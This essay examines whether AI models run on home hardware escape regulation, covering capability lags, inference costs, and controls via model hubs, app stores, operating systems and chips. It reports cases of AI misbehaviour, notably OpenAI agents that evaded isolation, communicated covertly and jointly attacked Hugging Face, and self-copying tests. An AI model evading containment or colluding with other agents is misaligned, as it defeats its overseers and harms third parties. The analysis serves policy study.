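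This result does not prove that models are harmless. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish, and because so few people did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case. But they also supplied a laboratory and all the materials, which made the job easier than it would be for a real attacker.

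Results from written tests are more worrying. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that leading models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment failed. On open-ended questions, they exceeded AISI's expert baseline by up to 60%. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

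These findings are compatible with the trial. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or how to judge the answer. The tests may therefore be better evidence of how much a model could help trained biologists, whom Hong and colleagues did not study. Trained biologists need less help, but they are more likely to succeed with it.

There is much less evidence about open-weight models. In a CAISI test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on the GPQA-Diamond science questions, close to Mythos Preview's 93%, so it may well have similar textbook knowledge. CAISI's test did not measure whether that knowledge would help anyone in a laboratory.

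Hong and colleagues' trial is relevant to home computers even though it used only hosted models. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model runs on a gaming card and scored about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which belongs to one of the model families in the trial. A person with such a card can therefore already get roughly the kind of help that some participants had, or somewhat less.

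### When a capability would reach one machine

The measured lags allow a rough estimate of when a personal machine could run a model with a given capability:

*arrival date* = *date of the first hosted model with it* + *lag for a gaming card* + *extra lag for long tasks*

Epoch AI measured the gaming-card lag at 6 to 12 months in 2025. Long tasks may lengthen that lag by up to about 3 months, judging by AISI's study, in which GLM-5.2 was 4 months behind on short tasks and nearly 7 on long ones. With zero to 3 months added, a capability that involves long tasks would take 6 to 15 months to reach a gaming card. For comparison, the table also applies AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months to open-weight models of any size.

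Zero Energy, in the last row, is AISI's hardest simulated company network, and nobody deliberately built a way into it. In December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run without human help. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra in September.

| Capability | First hosted model | Open-weight model of any size | Model on one gaming card |
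|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks, at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | June 2026 (measured) | August 2026 to February 2027 |
| Complete attacks on software, at the level of Mythos Preview | April 2026 | August to November 2026 | October 2026 to July 2027 |
| Breaking into Zero Energy, as GPT-6 Astra did | September 2026 | January to April 2027 | March to December 2027 |

If these dates are right, small models may already match the best hosted model of February 2026 at short hacking tasks. The later dates seem more plausible for complete attacks, because the best small model in García-Carrasco and colleagues' test failed a third of the harder runs even when it only had to crash a program.

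The estimate assumes the lags stay the same. The lags would grow if open-weight developers could not reproduce Mythos Preview's jump or stopped publishing their best models. Restricting access to the best hosted models would also lengthen the lags by hindering distillation. Better distillation or compression methods would shorten them.

It also assumes that the gaming-card lag, which Epoch AI measured on general questions and users' preferences, applies to hacking. This is the weakest assumption, because small models' weaker factual knowledge may hold them back more in a difficult attack than on those tests. AISI could settle the question by testing a model with 27 billion parameters on its 70 tasks.

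Another assumption is that the person at home has suitable scaffolding and enough time. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy took 15 hours and 73 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A small model on a slow machine might take weeks to process the same number of tokens, or might get stuck before finishing.

When a capability arrives also depends on the machine. Someone with a 512 GB desktop can run a large open-weight model, if it fits, instead of waiting for a small one. GLM-5.2 fits at 4 bits, so for that person the first capability in the table probably arrived in June 2026. Kimi K3 is too big for such a machine, and if open-weight models keep growing, its owner will have to wait for smaller ones.

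Even if the dates are right, they don't show how much damage someone could do with the model. Zero Energy had automatic protection against malicious software but no security staff, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. By the time a gaming card can run a model as good as GPT-6 Astra, well-run organisations will have had 6 to 15 months to use hosted models to find and repair flaws in their systems. Hospitals and water companies with old equipment may not have done so.

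For biological weapons, the formula has no starting date to add the lag to, because no trial has shown that a hosted model makes a novice much more likely to succeed in the laboratory. If a later trial shows this, there may be little time left to respond. Hong and colleagues ended their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, the same month that Alibaba released its 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model. A trial of today's best hosted models could take as long, and by the time the results came out, people might already be able to download a model of similar ability and run it at home.

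## How much inference serious harm needs

A gaming card that can run a capable model usually runs one copy of it, at perhaps 50 tokens per second. Even if that model is good at hacking, people who favour excluding personal machines can defend the third premise by arguing that one slow copy does little, and that large-scale harm takes hundreds or thousands of fast copies, which only a data center can run.

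### Buying performance with inference

This defence has become more plausible since developers began improving results by letting models work for longer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites an estimate that a tenfold increase in inference on a task can help as much as a three- to tenfold increase in training, although the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude.

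How much extra inference helps depends on the task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave leading models much larger token budgets than usual. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. Nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test. Hacking is one of the tasks that benefit most. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rates rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled.

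Companies already used much of their computing for inference before reasoning models existed. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) reports that inference accounted for 60% of the energy Google used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021. That figure mostly reflects how many people used the models rather than how long the models ran on each request.

Ord concludes that a shift towards inference would "somewhat" reduce the risks of open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights still has to pay to run them. An earlier version, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), made the same claim without "somewhat". The qualification seems right, because Ord makes an exception for people who need high performance on only a few tasks, such as getting information for a chemical or biological weapon. They can afford a lot of inference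 for each task, so a weaker model may be good enough.

If serious harm does require a data center, it would have to happen where controls work best. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) lists twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. But that finding applies to large commercial providers, and Ansari treats models on consumer hardware as a gap in coverage.

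### Why batching favours data centers

A home computer running a model usually reads the weights from memory for one request at a time. A data center batches many users' requests, so each time it reads the weights, it calculates a token for every request in the batch.

An RTX 5090 gaming card running a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs about 9 milliseconds per token to read the 16 GB of weights but less than 1 millisecond for the arithmetic, so its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. With a large enough batch, an H100 running at 30% of its top arithmetic speed could generate about 4,600 tokens per second across all its users. That is about 41 times the gaming card's limit of 112 tokens per second for a single request. The H100's arithmetic is only about three times as fast, and the rest of the difference comes from batching.

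The owner of a gaming card can use batches too. When the work is many short, separate texts, such as fraudulent emails, the card could in theory generate almost 1,600 tokens per second. A long hacking task is harder to batch because each copy of the agent needs its own KV cache, and the card has only 16 GB left for all the caches.

### A simulated attack on one machine

At 50 tokens per second, a machine running continuously generates 4.3 million tokens a day. AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, provides a rough test of whether that is enough for a serious attack. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

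Each attempt has a budget of 100 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. The open-weight Kimi K3 finished in 1 of 10 attempts when UK AISI / CAISI tested it.

If the model had to generate all 100 million tokens, one attempt would take the machine 23 days. But the budget also counts the tokens the model reads, as McFadyen and colleagues explain. An agent's software normally sends the model the whole history of the task at every step, so the same text is counted many times.

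AISI reports that an attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, which allows an estimate of how many tokens the model generated. Anthropic's list prices were $25 per million generated tokens and $0.50 per million tokens of text its servers had stored from an earlier step. Even if all the other tokens were stored text, the cheapest kind, $85 would pay for at most 1.4 million generated tokens. One split that fits the total is 1 million generated tokens, 2 million tokens of new text and 97 million tokens of stored text.

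The table applies this split to a gaming card that runs a 27-billion-parameter model, again assuming 100 trillion FLOP per second for reading.

| What the card does with the 100 million tokens | Time per attempt |
|---|---|
| Generates all of them | 23 days |
| Generates 1 million and processes the other 99 million in full | 20 hours |
| Generates 1 million, processes 2 million and keeps its results for the rest | 6 hours |

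The real times would be longer, because long texts slow down both reading and writing. The card may also run out of memory for the history. The agent would then have to summarise it more often and might lose something important.

A 27-billion-parameter model may not be able to finish the attack, however long it runs. Kimi K3 can, but it is about a hundred times larger. A long attack with it would probably need four Mac Studios with 512 GB each. At their limit of 16 tokens per second, each attempt would take about 20 hours if Kimi K3 splits its tokens as Opus does. Ten attempts would take a little over eight days. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 65%.

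So a shortage of inference would not prevent this attack, although the hardware would cost tens of thousands of dollars. On a real network, the attack might fail for lack of time, because a company's security staff could notice the first failed attempt and block the next nine. The simulated network had no defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

### Hundreds of agents at once

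OpenAI's agents used far more inference when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, an American organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, describes the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for a hacking test and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 joined the attack.

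The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. METR found that together the agents reached milestones that none of them could have reached alone.

OpenAI removed some of the numbers from METR's report, so the total amount of inference isn't public. If each of the 1,200 agents had written 50 tokens per second without a break, they would have generated about 5.2 billion tokens a day. One machine writing 50 tokens per second would need more than three years to generate that many. Hugging Face would have repaired the flaws long before then.

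This supports the defence, but it doesn't show that a serious break-in needs hundreds of agents. Nobody planned the attack efficiently, and output from one of the agents coordinating it included a complaint about "too many duplicate efforts". When AISI tested the security of its own systems, one leading model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150 in tokens.

Model quality matters as well as the number of copies. Redwood Research, whose staff took part in the investigation, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Most of the rest apparently came from an internal OpenAI model, which nobody can download.

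### Patience, more machines and falling costs

Someone with a slow machine can partly compensate by waiting longer. In an illustration from AISI, a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. The gaming card in the earlier example could get through 50 million tokens in a few hours. After that, each further gain takes twice as many tokens as the last, both in a data center and at home. A data center that uses a thousand times as many tokens on one task has doubled the number only about ten more times.

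Waiting works best when the target stays the same. Files stolen from a company that never updates its software will still be useful next month, but an attacker exploiting a flaw revealed by a newly published Firefox fix has to finish before users install the update.

Using several machines can save time. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that had the same total budget, counting the ten as successful if any one of them succeeded. At the largest budgets, the ten attempts scored 3 to 6 points higher on FrontierMath and two programming tests. At smaller budgets, the single attempt did better. Ten separate home computers could therefore probably replace one that is ten times faster, if each has time for a long attempt and someone can tell which attempt succeeded. The comparison did not include hacking tasks.

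An attacker who can't wait can rent chips. AISI's hacking runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt with the open-weight GLM-5.2 would cost $46. Even harms that need a data center's chips may therefore not need many of them, and such a small order would hardly stand out to the cloud company.

Inference is also getting cheaper. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite an estimate that its unit cost fell by 90% in 18 months. If the computing needed for a job fell at that pace, a job that takes one machine 1,200 days now would take it 12 days in three years. A home user would gain less, because some of the savings come from better chips and competition between providers, neither of which speeds up a card they already own.

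But newer models also do more with the same number of tokens. AISI measured the length of hacking tasks by how long they take a person. In February 2026 it found that the length of task models could complete 80% of the time within 2.5 million tokens had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since done much better than that trend predicted.

### Models that copy themselves

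An attacker could also gather inference by taking over other people's computers. In theory, a model could do this itself by copying its weights to each new machine and running there. METR studied this threat in 2024 and concluded that nothing decisive seemed to prevent such models from growing to the equivalent of thousands or millions of people, and that they could get graphics chips in many ways. The Longterm Wiki reproduces these conclusions.

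Palisade, a research group, later tested whether models could copy themselves and reported a success rate of 81%. Live in the Future points out that the conditions were easy because Palisade told the agents to copy themselves, the target machines had a known kind of weakness, and all had graphics chips that could run the model.

Most home computers don't have such chips. Even at 4 bits per weight, a copy of GLM-5.2 would have to be spread over a dozen gaming computers in different homes. Every token would have to pass through all of them over ordinary internet connections, and the copy would stop working whenever an owner switched one off. A 27-billion-parameter model would fit on one graphics card, but the owner would probably notice the noise and that games ran much slower.

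Consumer hardware could therefore host scattered copies of small models, but it would be poorly suited to running many very capable ones. METR thought that even fairly weak systems could earn significant money, for instance by email fraud. A system with money would do better to rent data-center chips, so checks on cloud customers would probably do more against this threat than controls on home computers.

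### Which harms grow with inference

The defence holds best where the amount of harm depends on how many capable copies are running at once.

| Harm | What more inference adds | Does the defence hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated attacks on many well-defended networks | More copies searching, sharing results and attacking at once | Yes, for now |
| A large population of self-copying models | More copies, in proportion to the chips available | Mostly |
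| A break-in at one poorly defended company | A better chance of success, with shrinking gains | Weakly |
| Fraud or disinformation | More messages, until the accounts or victims run out | Not for small campaigns |
| Abusive images of a particular person | Very little, since one image can do the harm | No |
| Advice on making a biological weapon | Little, once the model can give the right answer | No |

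A machine generating 50 tokens per second could write the largest disinformation campaign Puri describes in just over two days. Advice on biological weapons takes even less inference. At 20,000 tokens per answer, the same machine could answer more than 200 questions a day, far more than one person could act on in a laboratory. The person's skill and the model's knowledge would limit the harm long before the machine's speed.

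Extra inference may not make up for missing knowledge, either. McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on a set of difficult medical questions from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, and the models' scores improved by only 0.3 points. If the same is true of biology questions, a small model that lacks the knowledge it needs won't acquire it by running for a week. But the models in that test had no tools, and a local model that can search scientific papers might do better.

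## Model hubs, app stores and operating systems as control points

Generating abusive images or advice on weapons takes so little inference that a personal device can do it without a data center. Someone who accepts this can still oppose regulating the devices. The fourth premise of the argument for exclusion is that other measures address the remaining risk better. One candidate is regulating the companies whose software people use to find, install and run models.

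Even people who run models at home usually depend on a model hub, an app store or software developer, and an operating-system company, any of which could in principle refuse to cooperate. The effect of a refusal depends on whether the company can tell what a model is for and block it, how many competitors would supply it instead, and how easily users can bypass the company.

### What a model hub can see

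Hugging Face is the dominant hub. Nvidia, which agreed in September 2026 to buy it, says the site has more than 3 million models and 18 million users. Some kinds of misuse are concentrated too. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) finds that sexual AI videos come disproportionately from a few models, including Wan 2.x. It also finds that people get Wan variants largely from a few sites such as Civitai, which specialises in image and video models.

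A hub's staff are better placed than a chip seller to judge a model because they can read its description, check who uploaded it and run it to see what it produces. Hugging Face's rules, archived in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, forbid sexual content involving minors and sexual content made without the subject's consent. They let the company remove a model or close the uploader's account. Under one clause, apparently for Australian users, uploaders must minimise the risk that people use a model to make child abuse or pro-terror material. Another lets the company act against content outside its listed categories, though ConductAtlas notes that the clause sets no criteria for doing so.

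Hugging Face has 3 million models to check and seems to depend heavily on reports from users. According to its *Moderation* page, reporting a model opens a public discussion. Other users can then add evidence, but the discussion also alerts the uploader, and a woman who finds a model of herself may not want to announce it.

The eSafety Commissioner's *Hugging Face*, a page from Australia's online safety regulator, explains that a security company scans the hub's models for malicious code. These automatic scans protect people who download a model, but not people who appear in the images it may produce. Scanning for a harmful purpose is much harder, because an image model that can undress a stranger in a photo may be the same file that a designer uses to edit furniture catalogues. GitHub, the main site for sharing software, therefore considers how the owner of a suspect project has configured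 and marketed it. Moderators have little to judge if the uploader writes no description.

### What happened when Civitai deleted its models

The most instructive removals so far were at Civitai in 2025, mainly under pressure from payment companies. That spring the site banned depictions of incest and self-harm and made content depicting real people harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers*. Its card processor still cut it off from 23 May, as 404 Media reported in *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

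The same month, Civitai banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited new laws as well as the payment companies. In July a competitor, Tensor.Art, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. So a few payment companies can change what a commercial hub offers within weeks, though they have no such influence over people who share files for free.

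Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, but it had given uploaders some notice, and its users organised an archive first. By July, 404 Media had traced more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, as reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The archivists had given them names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity would not find them. Users instead typed a model's old name into a separate website, which gave them a link to the new copy.

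Roughly a tenth of the deleted models were back on a large public hub within about two months, and nobody knows how many more are on private disks.

Hugging Face did not act quickly against the copies. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that a model for making sexual images of an actress with a teenage appearance had been available for almost five months. After Transformer sent Hugging Face links to this and similar models, the company removed only some of them and left the main uploaders' accounts open.

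Hugging Face could have automatically caught exact copies of files deleted from Civitai. Civitai labels each file with a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and identical files have the same hash on any site. Hugging Face could have compared the hashes of the deleted files with those of its own files. But changing a single character in a file changes its hash, so this would have stopped only uploaders who left their files unaltered.

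Many of these files were also easy to replace because they were LoRAs, small add-on files like those offenders make on ordinary laptops. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfakes on Demand*, which summarizes research on thousands of image models from both hubs, reports that making a LoRA takes few resources. Someone who can't find a deleted LoRA of a classmate or film star can make another from photographs.

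Removal still makes casual misuse less convenient. Before the ban, a person could find a model of a celebrity by typing her name into Civitai. Afterwards, they had to know that the archive existed, find its website and follow a link to a file with a meaningless name. That probably deters people who act on impulse, but it doesn't affect people who already have the file. Hugging Face could also hide the thousands of language models that people have modified to remove refusals, with much the same result.

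### Models that run on the hub's own computers

Hugging Face has more control over its Spaces, web pages where people can run a model without installing anything. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, examined the most popular Spaces for AI Forensics, a European non-profit. They used a language model to read the code of those that produce images or video, and found that only 3% checked the output for explicit content and none checked the user's request. They also tested the models behind the top image-editing Spaces, and seven of nine undressed a computer-generated woman when asked in plain words.

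To see what people wanted, researchers set up Spaces that recorded requests and returned only an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 unique requests, 73% of them sexual. About 50 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor. These figures are approximate because a second model sorted the requests and people checked only a sample. Nobody knows how many of the pictures showed real people.

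Hugging Face has reportedly said that it can't technically filter requests or scan results across the whole platform. Senator Maggie Hassan asked it to explain exactly what prevents this, in a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). Her scepticism seems fair. The few Spaces that check their output mostly use a filter that comes with Stable Diffusion, a popular image model, and Hugging Face could require a similar filter as a condition of hosting. France's commissioner for children has referred the matter to the European Commission, the police reporting service and the media regulator, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). MLex reports that the Commission is examining the findings.

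Spaces are hosted, so none of this is evidence about local inference. It does suggest that many people who want such pictures would rather use a free web page than set up a model at home. Bouchaud and Semenzin write that people typically rely on cloud services for generation. Moderating those services would stop some of these people, but not the offenders on dark web forums who already avoid hosted tools.

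### A hub that belongs to a chip maker

Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, which could make the hub easier or harder to govern. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that Nvidia expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027, and that Justice Department officials have asked whether Nvidia would capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI".

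A regulator might like Nvidia's deal with Hugging Face, because Nvidia is a large American company that is already subject to export rules and has much to lose by breaking the law. But Nvidia also sells the chips people use to run downloaded models, so it profits when more models are available. It has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and to rival chips. In July 2026 both companies signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open weights and calling for targeted safeguards instead, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*.

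Removing models of teenage actresses would fit that position, but refusing to host a capable general model because it is good at hacking would not. TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'* reports that Nvidia has told investors that government restrictions may harm the platform.

### Programs that run local models

Most people run a downloaded model with a program such as Ollama or LM Studio. Of all the companies in the chain, the makers of these programs have the least power to block a model. Ollama's developers could drop a model from its library, but users can also load a file from a hub or a disk. Ollama's code is public, so if the developers added a check that blocked certain models, anyone could publish a version without it. LM Studio's code is not public, which makes a check harder to remove, but a user who ran into one could switch to another program in a few minutes.

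### "Nudify" apps in the app stores

App stores are much more concentrated. Outside China, nearly everyone with a phone gets apps from Apple or Google.

Both companies have rules that ought to exclude apps that digitally undress people in photos. Google bans apps that claim to do this, even as a prank, and requires generative apps to let users report offensive output. Apple bans "overtly sexual or pornographic material". In January 2026, *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, by the American watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, tested how well these rules worked. The group searched for words such as "nudify", gave the apps pictures of computer-generated women, and asked for nude or barely clothed versions.

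| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that could do this, January 2026 | 47 | 55 |
| Apps the company removed after the report | 28 (27 by the watchdog's count) | 31 |
| Further apps removed after a second report, April 2026 | 15 | 7 |

The January search found 64 different apps, 38 of which were in both stores. People had downloaded them more than 705 million times, but that total includes people who wanted only harmless features, such as making pet cartoons.

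All of these apps had passed review. One harmless-looking video app, which Apple rated suitable from age 9, made a topless dance video from a photograph of a woman in a sweater. A reviewer can miss this, because the app undresses people only when the user asks. The stores have less excuse for apps that anyone could find by searching for "nudify". By April, Apple's search box was suggesting such terms by itself, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*, which is also the source for the April removals. Thirty-one of the apps in that second report were rated suitable for minors.

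The removals show that the stores can act within hours once someone else finds the apps. Pressure on developers can also work. After the Tech Transparency Project contacted the Polish maker of a dress-up app, he quickly released an Android version with stronger filters on both uploaded photographs and generated images.

Most of these apps seem to send the photograph to a server, so removing them cuts a hosted service off from new customers. Other apps run the model on the phone itself. Both stores offer general-purpose apps that let the user download an open-weight model from Hugging Face and chat with it offline. Reviewers can examine such an app and any models its developer recommends, but they can't know which models users will load later. Using the app also doesn't require the store or the developer to see the conversation.

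Apple forbids apps from downloading code that changes what they do, but it has allowed them to download model weights, which are data. App stores could require apps to load only models on an approved list. Someone would have to decide which of 3 million models belong on it, and users who disagreed would run the model they wanted on a computer instead.

### Phones and personal computers

The effect of a store's decision depends on the operating system. A developer signs a program by attaching a code that identifies who made it and shows whether anyone has changed it. The operating system checks this signature before the program runs. Apple uses the check to keep unapproved programs off the iPhone. On computers, the check mostly serves to warn the owner.

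| Device | Where programs can come from | What happens with an unapproved program |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Apple's store, plus other stores in some regions | It does not run |
| Android phone | Google's store, other stores or a website | The owner usually gets a warning |
| Mac | Apple's store or any website | The owner can override a warning |
| Windows PC | Microsoft's store or any website | The owner can usually override a warning |
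| Linux PC | Anywhere | Usually nothing |

Even on an iPhone, people can run models without going through the App Store. A hobbyist with a free developer account can sign a program for their own phone, though they have to re-sign it every seven days. A web page can also run a small model in the phone's browser. Android is becoming somewhat less open. In August 2025 Google announced that developers who distribute apps outside its store would also have to verify their identities, beginning in four countries in September 2026. Google would then know who wrote a program but not which models people run with it.

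A signature check also covers only the program. Once the owner has an approved program that can load models, the operating system treats a file of dangerous weights like any other data file.

The tightest controls are on phones, which can run only small models. An ordinary phone has room for a model with about 7 billion parameters at 4 bits. A model with 27 billion parameters, let alone GLM-5.2, needs a computer, and its owner can install any software on it. Apple could lock the Mac as firmly as the iPhone, but programmers who buy Macs to run their own unfinished programs would then have to buy something else. If Microsoft locked Windows, the owner of a gaming PC could install Linux.

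### What legislators can ask of an operating system

Operating-system companies now supply their own small models. Since 2025, Apple has let developers use the model on recent iPhones, which has about 3 billion parameters. Apple's software checks requests and answers on the phone, and its terms prohibit developers from building certain uses. Google and Microsoft offer similar models with protections.

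These checks bring back the input and output filters that are usually missing when a model runs locally, without the company having to read anyone's conversations. But they cover only the built-in model, and someone whose request it refuses can load a different one. The built-in model also has only 3 billion parameters, so it is unlikely to help much with a serious attack even without the checks.

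Legislators have started to put duties on this layer for another reason, to protect children. California's AB 1043, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, takes effect in January 2027. When an adult sets up a device for a child, the operating system has to ask for the child's age or date of birth, but the law doesn't require proof. Apps can then request a signal that places the user in one of four groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. A company that breaks the law can owe up to $2,500 for each affected child, or $7,500 if the violation is intentional.

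The developer of a program for running local models could use that age signal to keep children out. AB 1043 shows that a legal duty on operating systems is politically possible, at least when it requires little. As signed, the law covers anyone who develops or controls an operating system for a general-purpose computer, which makes it awkward to apply in some cases. Apple can comply with an update, but volunteers who maintain a version of Linux may have no accounts through which to ask users' ages, and users can delete whatever the volunteers add.

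An age signal also contains no information about the model. To block particular models, an operating system would have to recognise them among the owner's files, which comes close to scanning those files.

### Censorship, competition and foreign hubs

Some people object to giving these companies more power over what others may run. Payment companies have used similar power to push lawful material off websites along with abusive material. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* describes how their campaign reached Itch.io, a shop for independent games. No court reviewed the decision, and one critic said the campaign was "hamstringing the future of arts and communication".

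Hubs make political choices too. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reports that the company took down models that imitate Xi's singing voice but left up similar models of Biden. Hugging Face has a complaints procedure, and its policy mentions independent bodies that settle disputes out of court, which is more than a customer gets from a card company. The objection is strongest if governments quietly ask companies to remove things that no law forbids. A law that named the forbidden models and allowed appeals would answer much of this objection, but would be slower.

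Competition law works against store controls. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Apple to let iPhone owners install other companies' app stores, and Apple has done so in the EU since March 2024. A similar Japanese law took full effect in December 2025. Apple still checks apps from these stores for malware, but it can't apply all of its content rules. In February 2025, a pornography app appeared in one of these stores over Apple's objections. A government that wants both competition and control over AI apps would have to make every store responsible for enforcing the controls, including small stores with few reviewers.

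A rule for American and European hubs would also not cover hubs in other countries. China has blocked Hugging Face, and developers there can publish on ModelScope, Alibaba's hub. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so if an American order removed one, users might download it from ModelScope instead. Users don't need a hub if someone shares the file directly. In March 2023, people spread Meta's first Llama model through file-sharing networks about a week after Meta offered it to selected researchers.

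If Hugging Face had refused to carry capable open-weight models, researchers would also have found its failures harder to study. Bouchaud and Semenzin used GLM-5.2 to read the code of the Spaces and one of Google's Gemma models to sort explicit requests, work that a hosted model's filters might have blocked. Exceptions for registered researchers might help universities, but probably not journalists or volunteers.

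Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues more generally that restricting access without offering supervised alternatives moves people to unmonitored places. Much of the evidence is indirect, such as chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had proof that employees were using forbidden public AI tools, most of which are hosted. The Civitai archive fits the argument more closely. Models on Civitai were named after the people they imitated, so a victim, a journalist or a police officer could search for them. After the ban, thousands of the same files were on Hugging Face under names that meant nothing to an outsider.

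## Controls built into consumer devices

Model hubs and app stores can't stop someone who already has the weights and a computer that accepts any software. To stop that person, a government would have to put the control in the machine itself. Engineers have mostly designed such controls for data-center chips, but manufacturers could in principle add some of them to gaming cards, desktops and laptops.

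| Control | Does it exist? | Would it work on chips already sold? | Whom would it affect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of powerful cards | Not for gaming cards | Yes, if owners come forward | Every owner of a covered card |
| Location reporting | Demonstrated on data-center chips | On some, after a software update | Every owner of a covered card |
| Licences that expire | Only as designs | No | Every buyer of a new chip |
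| Limits on one kind of workload | Nvidia tried one in 2021 | Only if owners install new software | Every owner of a covered card |
| Scanning on the device | Apple developed it but never launched it | Yes, through an update | Everyone who uses the operating system |

### Registers and location checks

A chip register gives each chip an identifier and records who has the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates registers of advanced AI chips as feasible soon, partly because few factories make the chips. Manufacturers could register new gaming cards in the same way.

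Keeping the register accurate would be much harder. The market research firm Jon Peddie Research counted about 35 million desktop graphics cards shipped in 2024, and people resell them, give them away and leave them in old computers. A government could register only the fastest cards, but it would then miss slower desktops with a lot of memory, like the Mac Studio. The register might still help officials notice someone who buys hundreds of cards, but it would not record what any card computes.

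Location reporting was designed to catch smugglers. A server at a known place sends the chip a request, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

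A location check could reveal that a graphics card meant for Malaysia has gone to China. It wouldn't help against someone who bought a card legally and uses it at home to make abusive images. A computer without an internet connection can't respond to the check, so officials would have to either ignore the missing response or treat every disconnected gaming computer as suspicious.

### Chips that need a licence to keep running

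A chip could also stop or slow down unless it regularly receives a new digital licence. In one design that Ansari describes, 10,000 small security circuits are spread across the chip, and each controls a piece of essential logic. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. In another design, a chip whose licence has expired drops to 1% of its computing performance.

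That second design would limit local inference less than it seems. A gaming card whose arithmetic ran at 1% of the speed assumed earlier could still generate about 18 tokens per second with a 27-billion-parameter model, because generating text for one user needs little arithmetic. Processing a prompt as long as a novel would take an hour and a half instead of a minute, which would badly slow an agent but hardly affect someone who asks short questions. To stop both uses, the chip would also have to restrict access to its memory.

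No chip has licensing of this kind yet. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years before enough data centers have the new chips. If work had begun in April 2026, when Ansari published these figures, data centers would reach that point between late 2031 and 2034. Consumers would probably take longer, since many keep a computer until it breaks, and the old cards would go on working without a licence.

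A chip at home is also harder to protect than one in a data center. Ansari argues that governments should aim for chips that show signs of tampering, because they can't expect tamper-proof ones. International nuclear inspectors use seals this way, but a seal is useful only if someone checks it. A government can inspect a few hundred data centers but can't regularly inspect tens of millions of homes.

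Whoever issues the licences could also turn off other people's computers. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that such switches would help hackers and hostile governments. Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying so, but the danger is real, especially if one stolen key could disable computers in homes and hospitals around the world. Ansari reports proposals to require the approval of several governments, which would make it harder for any one of them to abuse the switches.

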